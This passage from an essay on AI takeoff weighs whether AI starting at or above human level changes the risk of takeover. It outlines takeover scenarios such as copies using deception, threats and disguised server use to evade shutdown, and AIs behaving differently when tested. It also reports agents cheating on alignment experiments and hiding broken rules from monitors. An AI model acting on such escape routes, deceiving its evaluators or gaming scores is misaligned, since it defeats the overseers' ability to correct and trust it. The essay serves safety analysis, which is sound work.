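The copies could check a vast amount of software for flaws. But no copy would finish a theory that takes one person a year of building ideas on earlier ideas, if the work can't be divided. At this speed, it would take 53 minutes. The copies could also design a million experiments, but the phase would end before they saw results from any that required even the 30-minute training runs of Chen and colleagues.

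People would then have to read what the copies wrote. If each copy produced one report and a thousand people each read one a day, reading them all would take almost three years. The Next Web reports that human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic in 2026, because Claude was producing so much code. Other AI systems could sort the reports, but people would have to trust those systems as well.

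The copies could also spend their 3,200 person-years making AI more capable. Byrnes guesses that at most 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive brain-like AI from superintelligence. If that work needed no experiments and could be divided perfectly among a million copies, they would finish it in a tenth of a second. Since he also expects a training run to take a couple of weeks, training would probably account for most of the delay.

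### Years at human level

MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the extinction risk from AI, argues that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. It notes that AI systems in board games and protein structure prediction spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. Shlegeris replied in 2025 that the problem would look very different if AI systems about as good as people existed for several years first.

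By then, Shlegeris argued, everyone would know that AI was extremely important. Researchers could study when AI systems turn against their developers and test remedies. They could use the systems for safety research, or give them jobs that would be too risky to give a superintelligence. The human-level systems might be dangerous too, but people could probably control them. He still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. Another critic in the discussion thought a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely.

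Their opponents doubted that people would use the time well. One of them wrote that all the hopeful stories looked far-fetched to him and would probably fail for related reasons. If so, having many such stories would reduce the risk much less than it seems. Shlegeris answered that MIRI should discuss those years even if it thought they wouldn't help, because many of its critics disagree with it on this point.

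His argument depends on having years. With ten seconds, the public would learn nothing and researchers could try no remedies, except on saved copies.

### The first critical try

MIRI has another argument, which doesn't depend on how long the human-level phase lasts. Many faults may appear only when an AI is powerful enough to do irreversible harm, so people have to get the solution right on their "first critical try". Yudkowsky compared this to raising a dragon in a city. People can learn a lot from a baby dragon, but however slowly it grows, they find out whether their methods work on an adult only when it is strong enough to burn the city down.

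Shlegeris agreed that people can't remove all the risk, but he denied that methods which work on weaker systems will probably fail on stronger ones. He compared such methods to a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too. He thought it mattered more which ability changed. He distinguished the level of ability at which AI systems start to want to take over from the level at which they could succeed. If they want to take over long before they could, researchers can observe the problem in weak systems and test fixes. If they could succeed long before they want to, people will have very capable systems that are willing to help. The situation is worst when the two levels are close together, and rapid progress shortens the time between them.

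Another participant answered with the example of a satellite that runs one set of software in tests and another at launch. Engineers could test it as often as they liked and still not know how it would behave in orbit. An AI might also behave differently in tests if it can tell a test from a real opportunity to seize power.

Yudkowsky illustrated his pessimism with a hypothetical case in which 24 things change between the safe situation and the dangerous one. People see 12 of them coming in weaker systems and correctly imagine another six. The last six surprise them, and a third of their solutions fail. He concluded that everyone would then die. A reader objected that two-thirds of the solutions would still work, which should be plenty if any one of them is enough.

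The objection changes the odds a lot. If each of three independent safeguards has a two-thirds chance of working, all three will work about 30% of the time, and at least one will work about 96% of the time. But the safeguards may well not be independent, since an AI that can deceive one monitor can probably deceive others like it.

A human-level phase lasting a few years would be more useful than one lasting a few seconds, even though Yudkowsky is right that no amount of time turns a weak system into a strong one. The extra time would help people build safeguards that fail for different reasons. How much it helps depends on how closely the last system people can safely study resembles the first one they can't.

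### Using AI for safety work

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a plan for using such years, based on two feedback loops. In the capability loop, more capable AI helps developers build still more capable AI. In the safety loop, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next system safe, judge its risks and hold back development when necessary. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to stay ahead of the capability loop or slow it down.

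The best time for this is what he calls the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to help enormously with safety but can't yet disempower humanity. If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, he sees a case for doing it then, because they would have the most useful AI to work with. He admits that there may be no sweet spot, or that AI may pass through it too quickly:

Time in the sweet spot = range of ability it covers / speed of progress

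If the sweet spot covered 5 points on Epoch's index and AI gained 15 points a year, it would last four months. At ten times that pace, it would last 12 days. The 5-point width is made up, and nobody knows the real width.

Carlsmith lists other ways the plan could fail. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, the AI may sabotage the research while doing other work properly, or companies may put too little effort into it. In a later comment, he says it is quite possible that making AI more capable is easier to automate than making it safe.

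Byrnes thinks this is how brain-like AI will turn out. By the time it could contribute to safety research, he argues, it could very easily invent superintelligence. The developers would already be close to superintelligence and would need only a bit more trial and error, whereas safety research requires people to anticipate new problems. He also sees a dilemma about secrecy. If the method becomes public, others will build superintelligence before anyone can finish the safety work. If it stays secret, outsiders can't join the research or judge the risk.

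Byrnes compares how easy the two tasks are, but people can sometimes choose the harder one. For example, developers could give a system only safety problems and keep it away from its own code. His objection is strongest where many groups could build the same system, because all of them would have to make that choice. The objection is weaker for LLMs, which need much more computing power and may need far more research before they reach superintelligence.

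### AI research by AI in 2026

AI companies have started to measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's index uses a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic calls "leading" the work. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

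Anthropic measured itself, using internal messages and other records. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists yet and that using AI to judge AI work is risky. Other companies might count the same work differently.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much faster research goes. Suppose the 26% that Claude led took no time, while the rest took as long as before and the two parts couldn't be done at once. The whole would then go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the true speed-up could be greater. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence best guess, made from outside the company, that AI helps Anthropic about as much as making its staff work 1.55 times as fast.

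In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

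Public tests also show rapid progress, though on narrower skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI must use a published paper's code and data to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later, but reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which result is worth looking for.

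### Claude as a safety researcher

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can do safety research. In April 2026 it published an experiment in which a weak model taught a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score was 0 if the stronger model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its full ability.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers reached a score of 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. The copies worked 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each, at a cost of about $18,000. Later attempts built on the results of earlier ones, so these results don't show that enough copies of Claude could have done the whole job in seconds.

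The results "vanished in production", according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic's technical account reports that the agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers hadn't expected. It concludes that AI can already do research on problems with a clear score, and that the main difficulty now is designing scores that agents can't exploit.

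Chen and colleagues tried to design better ones in their August study. For each of ten faults, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small model and shared the results. The agents never saw the test questions, and one test stayed hidden from them entirely. The experiment scored how much of the remaining room for improvement each method closed:

Share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

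For instance, an improvement from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. The overall score was a geometric mean, so it was zero if a method made no progress on even one test. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

The best method for each of the ten faults also improved results on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times the original size. This is some evidence that lessons from a weaker system carry over to a stronger one, but none of these models was powerful enough for the trials to resemble Yudkowsky's first critical try.

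Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150 attempts. Some of its lead was probably luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

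Monitors also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records, though they may have missed other cases. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid that they had broken a rule.

### Has the human-level phase begun?

The results from 2026 don't show that AI has reached human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Claude led about a quarter of the research at one company, under supervision, and its best safety results came on problems with clear scores. An AI can be very good at such problems and still be poor at choosing what to study or noticing that a test measures the wrong thing.

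But current AI already provides some of what people want from a human-level phase. Researchers can watch it cheat, practise correcting its faults and use it to find new methods. If a later system passed through human level in seconds, they would still have whatever they had learned from weaker ones. Those lessons would help most if the later system were a more capable LLM, and much less if it were a brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes expects, which might go wrong in different ways.

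People may not agree on when the phase begins. *Four Phases of AGI* describes human-level AI as a range with blurry boundaries, because a system's abilities don't all improve at the same rate. It also argues that society can make the phase longer. For example, companies have a reason to keep using human-level systems because they fit easily into jobs that people already do, although that reason weakens once a competitor can sell something better.

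## What the starting point implies for the danger of a fast takeoff

Two laboratories could have identical superintelligent programs on 1 October, one produced by a single training run that finished that morning and the other by improving a human-level system since January. If both programs run on the same kind of computer, with the same files and internet access, they have the same options. Knowing how each program reached its level wouldn't help anyone predict which was more dangerous.

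Now suppose the laboratories are in separate worlds. In the world that has had human-level AI since January, people have spent nine months watching such systems fail, repairing software, and taking business opportunities that only AI could find. People in the other world have done none of this. The two programs are still equally able, but the first world is better prepared for its program.

The extra months can also make things worse. During that time, people may let AI run factories, weapons and much of the economy. The program itself may collect money, passwords and human allies that a newly built one would lack. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano guesses that less than a year separates a world where AI only does research from one where it controls everything, including armed robots. Whether a longer route to superintelligence is safer therefore depends on what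 people do with the time.

### Four cases

| Start | Growth afterwards | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fast | The system can outplan people at once, and whatever they learn about it is soon out of date |
| High | Slow | People have time to study the system, but it may already be able to mislead them |
| Human level | Fast | A superhuman system arrives within days, in an almost unchanged world |
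| Human level | Slow | People hand AI more and more power before they find faults that appear only later |

If a human-level system became superintelligent in four days, people could save a copy and run some short tests, but companies couldn't repair much software and governments couldn't pass a law. The system would enter nearly the same world as one that started above human level. So starting above human level adds little danger if growth would have been fast anyway.

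A high starting point adds much more danger when growth is slow than when it is fast. With slow growth from human level, people would have years to work with systems whose plans they could mostly check, whereas a high start would mean spending those years with a system that might be deceiving them. Slow growth would still help. A system only slightly better than the best humans, with no money or machines, might fail to escape, and a year later it wouldn't be much more capable of escaping.

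A gradual route may also leave less time overall to prepare. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that superintelligence arrives sooner if weaker AI already speeds up research than if AI is unhelpful until it reaches human level, assuming the research is equally hard. With a high start, people might therefore have more years to prepare but no similar systems to learn from.

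### Opportunities that appear all at once

The best argument that a high start is more dangerous concerns unexploited opportunities, which Byrnes, like Yudkowsky and Christiano, calls "free energy". His examples in *Foom & Doom 1* are profitable deals nobody has made, computer chips nobody has hacked or secured, and people nobody has yet manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. The number of such opportunities depends on who is looking, so a superintelligence may find many in a market where a human trader finds none.

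Byrnes thinks the rapid rise he expects would open up enormous opportunities, and that whoever used them first could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to crush or take over all competitors without anyone's help. He also thinks early gains would lead to further ones, because an AI that steals some chips can use them to go after more.

Christiano thinks this picture leaves out most of what would happen first. He would expect a single failure to cause a rapid disaster if somebody were "magically given" an extraordinarily powerful AI. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that earlier systems would already have either killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training would tend to select against a system that hid its abilities. Earlier AI systems that do what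 people want could also take the opportunities that a hostile one could otherwise exploit.

Byrnes replies that a few intermediate systems wouldn't be enough. Even if mediocre general AI had been running on chips all over the world for five years, a superintelligence could still crush or outbid it. He says the same would be true with three or even five steps between today's world and superintelligence, because at least one step would open up enough opportunities to overwhelm everything that came before.

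### How many steps would be enough

A simple model shows when Byrnes would be right. Suppose the opportunities open to a superintelligence are worth *R* times as much as those open to today's AI. Progress between the two happens in *n* steps, and each step multiplies the value within reach by the same factor. Suppose also that existing systems take everything they can before the next one arrives. Each new system then finds:

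New opportunities / opportunities already taken = *R*^(1/*n*) − 1

| Number of steps | Ratio if *R* = 100 | Ratio if *R* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 | 45 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With five steps, a new system finds more than all earlier systems have taken, even if *R* is only 100. Byrnes's claim about three or five steps is therefore plausible. With 20 steps, the new system finds less than its predecessors already hold, even if *R* is 100,000. Nobody knows the value of *R*, but the model shows that enough small steps could change the outcome. Byrnes accepts this in principle but says progress would have to be far more gradual than he thinks plausible.

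If LLMs reach superintelligence, they look quite likely to do so in many small steps. Judging by the size of the steps on Epoch's index, getting from o1 to GPT-6 Astra took at least five, and Astra is not a superintelligence. A brain-like AI that appeared suddenly might get there in only one or two.

The steps also need time between them. Fifty steps in a week would hardly help, because nobody could secure the world's computers that quickly. The model also assumes that earlier systems keep what they have taken, but a new system might be able to hack into their computers and take it from them.

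### Why friendly AI might leave opportunities open

Some opportunities exist only for an AI that doesn't care about people. For instance, such an AI could threaten to release a biological weapon unless governments obeyed it. A friendly AI can't prevent this by making the threat first, so it has to protect people against such weapons, perhaps by helping them develop vaccines and better air filters. That may be much harder than making the weapon.

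Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that friendly AI would often fail to protect people from hostile AI because attack can be easier than defence, defenders lack resources, and people don't trust the friendly AI enough. For example, a government might refuse to let any AI inspect its nuclear command systems, while a hostile AI would break into them. Time with AI at human level would help with the lack of trust only if people used it to find out which systems deserved trust.

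In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also considers an AI that makes the world safe by itself, by securing or destroying every data centre and then deleting itself. He argues that such an AI would also have had a decisive advantage, so everything would still have depended on one system behaving well. This is a good objection to relying on a single AI, but it is weaker against Christiano's proposal, in which no particular act has to be decisive. Thousands of companies could each use AI to repair their own software without any of them ever controlling the world. They would need months or years to do this, so Christiano's proposal depends on slow growth as well as a human-level start.

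### A large enough population of human-level AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. In his scenario, the first AI that can do anything a person can do on a computer arrives around 2036, and the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

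That would be more than a thousand times Google's staff and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number might soon reach billions. Karnofsky thinks that if they worked together against people, they could win using only plans a human could have thought of.

Switching the AI systems off might not be easy. Karnofsky suggests that they could use money, deception or threats to get people to rent buildings and servers for them. They could also make a company's computers appear to be doing normal work while using them for something else. Once they had a safe base, they could build up weapons and allies until governments hesitated to attack it. Spreading AI among many companies and countries wouldn't protect people if the AI systems all cooperated.

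More recent estimates are for fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Each million would do the work of 10 million to 100 million people, at least on tasks that don't have to wait for the physical world. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that if powerful AI comes soon, there will be enough hardware for only millions or tens of millions of copies.

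Karnofsky's argument shows that starting at human level doesn't guarantee safety. But he assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, so the starting point could still matter. A human-level phase gives people a chance to discover such a plot. If 100 million copies were plotting, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of giving itself away, about a hundred would do so on average.

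People might not respond to the problem, though. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems cause trouble here and there, but the world keeps using them because they are so profitable. He compares this to a revolution, in which people who seemed calm can start fighting openly once they believe they can win together. People are therefore much more likely to notice the problem than to solve it.

### AI that is still worse than people at some things

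An AI could also become dangerous before it reached human level. A system that could break into computers or speed up AI research might do great harm even if it couldn't manage a company. Its weaknesses would protect people only if its plan required the skills it lacked. Some Go programs that could beat the best humans had a blind spot that much weaker players could exploit, but only once someone had found it.

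Such systems might also act before they had a good chance of winning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons. An AI might overestimate itself or want something much smaller than control of the world. It might also expect its developers to replace it within months, and so prefer a small chance of success to none. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord for this last point.

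One of the main advantages of a gradual start is that if the first AI to rebel is weaker than humanity, people will probably defeat it and learn from the attempt, although some may be hurt. After a high start, the first attempt might succeed. But MIRI warns that people can draw the wrong lesson from early failures. The first systems to try deceiving their developers are bad at it, so some observers conclude that AI deception isn't a threat.

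The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI can do harm before it reaches human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. People can learn from incidents like this only while the systems involved are still weak enough to stop.

### Luuk's chain of conditions

A superintelligence could be very dangerous in principle and still fail to cause a rapid disaster. Luuk sets out what would have to happen:

- *T1*: A superintelligent agent exists.
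- *T2*: It already has the knowledge it needs (T2a), or it doesn't (T2b).
- *T3*: If it lacks that knowledge, it gets it quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- *T4*: It turns the knowledge into enough control to cause a catastrophe, quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- *T5*: Knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe.
- *T6*: It misuses that ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

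"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" means over months or years. A fast catastrophe follows if these conditions hold together:

T1 and (T2a, or T2b with T3a) and T4a and T5 and T6a

A high start satisfies only condition T1. The chain begins once a superintelligence exists, however it came about, which is consistent with the example of the two identical programs. A human-level phase can still affect the later conditions, because people could use that time to better secure important systems, making fast control (T4a) less likely, or to correct faulty goals, making misuse (T6a) less likely.

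Suppose, for illustration, that a new superintelligence has a 40% chance of already knowing enough, and a 30% chance of learning it quickly if it doesn't. The chance that it soon has the knowledge is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it then has a 50% chance of gaining control quickly and a 60% chance of misusing that control quickly, and T5 always holds, the chance of a fast catastrophe by this route is 0.58 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 17%.

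That figure is a minimum. Luuk describes the chain as sufficient but not necessary, because a catastrophe could also happen slowly or by accident. For example, an AI that took two years to gain control without anyone noticing would fail T4a but still cause a disaster. Multiplying the conditions therefore can't show that the total risk after a high start is low.

Luuk describes three routes through the chain. A dangerous system, such as a weapon, may already exist, and the AI only has to get past a few permissions to reach it. The whole route may be digital, so the AI can test ideas and gain access at computer speed. Or the AI may have to invent new physical technology, in which case slow experiments would probably prevent a fast catastrophe, however intelligent the AI was.

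Luuk's reassurance does not extend to the digital route. He accepts that restricting what AI can do would ultimately be futile if every complex system contained a flaw giving access to something critical and a superintelligence would find it. People would then have to rely on the AI's goals being right. But he denies that superintelligence alone makes this true, since the AI must also find the flaw, be able to reach it and use it before anyone responds.

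His chain is a good answer to anyone who thinks a high starting point automatically leads to catastrophe. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes because he expects many of the unexploited opportunities to be digital, such as unsecured chips, or to involve manipulating people, and neither kind necessarily requires a slow experiment.

### How much the starting point adds

Let *p* be the chance of a high start, *a* the chance of disaster after a high start, and *h* the chance of disaster after a human-level start. Then:

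Total risk = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*h* = *h* + *p*(*a* − *h*)

The last term is how much the possibility of a high start adds to the risk. If *p* = 0.2, *a* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3, the total risk is 0.34, and the last term accounts for 0.04 of it. These numbers, like the others in the table below, are only illustrations.

| Belief | *p* | *a* | *h* | Total | Added by high start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
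| The example above | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| High start likely, human-level phase little help | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| High start unlikely, human-level phase very useful | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| High start fairly likely, human-level phase very useful | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The possibility of a high start may add little to the risk, even in the view of the people who argue about it most. Byrnes thinks a high start is likely but that a few intermediate steps wouldn't help, which makes *a* and *h* similar. Christiano thinks earlier systems would help a great deal but that a sudden leap is unlikely, which makes *p* small. The difference *p*(*a* − *h*) is small in both cases, although their estimates of the total risk may differ widely. It is large only for someone who thinks both that a high start is likely and that a human-level phase would have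 prevented many of the disasters.

MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. If *h* is at least 0.9, *a* can't be more than 0.1 higher, so with *p* = 0.2 the possibility of a high start adds at most 0.02 to the risk. But a critic mentioned earlier thought that three years with human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. With *a* = 0.5, that would put *h* at about 0.17, and the possibility of a high start would add about 0.07.

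The value of *h* is also an average over fast and slow growth. Suppose the two are equally likely after a human-level start, and the chance of disaster is 0.45 if growth is fast and 0.15 if it is slow. The average is 0.3, as in the example. Compared with *a* = 0.5, starting at human level then lowers the risk by 0.05 if growth is fast and by 0.35 if it is slow.

The formula may also count dangers with another cause as effects of the starting point. High starts may happen mostly with brain-like AI, which Byrnes expects to be harder to align than LLMs. If developers forced such a system to spend time at human level, the risk might fall from 0.5 to 0.45 rather than to 0.3. The high start would then add only 0.01 (0.2 × 0.05), and the rest of the gap would come from the kind of AI.

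### When the safety work has to happen

If Byrnes is right, people need methods for aligning and testing brain-like AI before such AI seems important to anyone. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that researchers can begin by studying the human brain, since it gives them some idea of how the AI would work. He doesn't expect governments to gain much time through regulation, because he thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to train a superintelligence once the method was known.

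In Christiano's view, more of the alignment work can happen later, when researchers can test ideas on increasingly capable systems. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get the first critical try right, but thinks they can learn from earlier failures. He also warns in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that companies can probably build useful AI products without solving alignment. People may therefore not do the alignment work, even though a long series of weaker systems gives them the chance.

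Karnofsky's argument implies that safety measures need to be in place by the time AI reaches human level, because the number of copies could grow so quickly afterwards. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) lists his four priorities: alignment research, standards and monitoring for dangerous abilities, successful AI companies that take safety seriously, and better information security. Standards and security take a long time to establish, so people would have to start on them well before the first human-level system existed.

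Luuk argues that in a fast takeoff, nobody will be able to reduce a running system's intelligence faster than it improves itself, so the limits he recommends, such as approval by several people, also have to be in place beforehand. These limits are useful whatever level of intelligence AI starts at. The reader who commented on *The Adolescence of Technology* similarly notes that many defences against large numbers of fast, human-level AI systems should also help against a single system that improves itself out of control.

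Other work helps with only one kind of start, and the formula can roughly guide how to divide effort between the two. With *p* = 0.2, lowering *h* by 0.1 reduces the total risk by 0.08, while lowering *a* by the same amount reduces it by 0.02. If both improvements take the same effort, work on a human-level start reduces the total risk four times as much. But some of that work can wait until human-level systems exist, while preparation for a high start has to be done before it happens.
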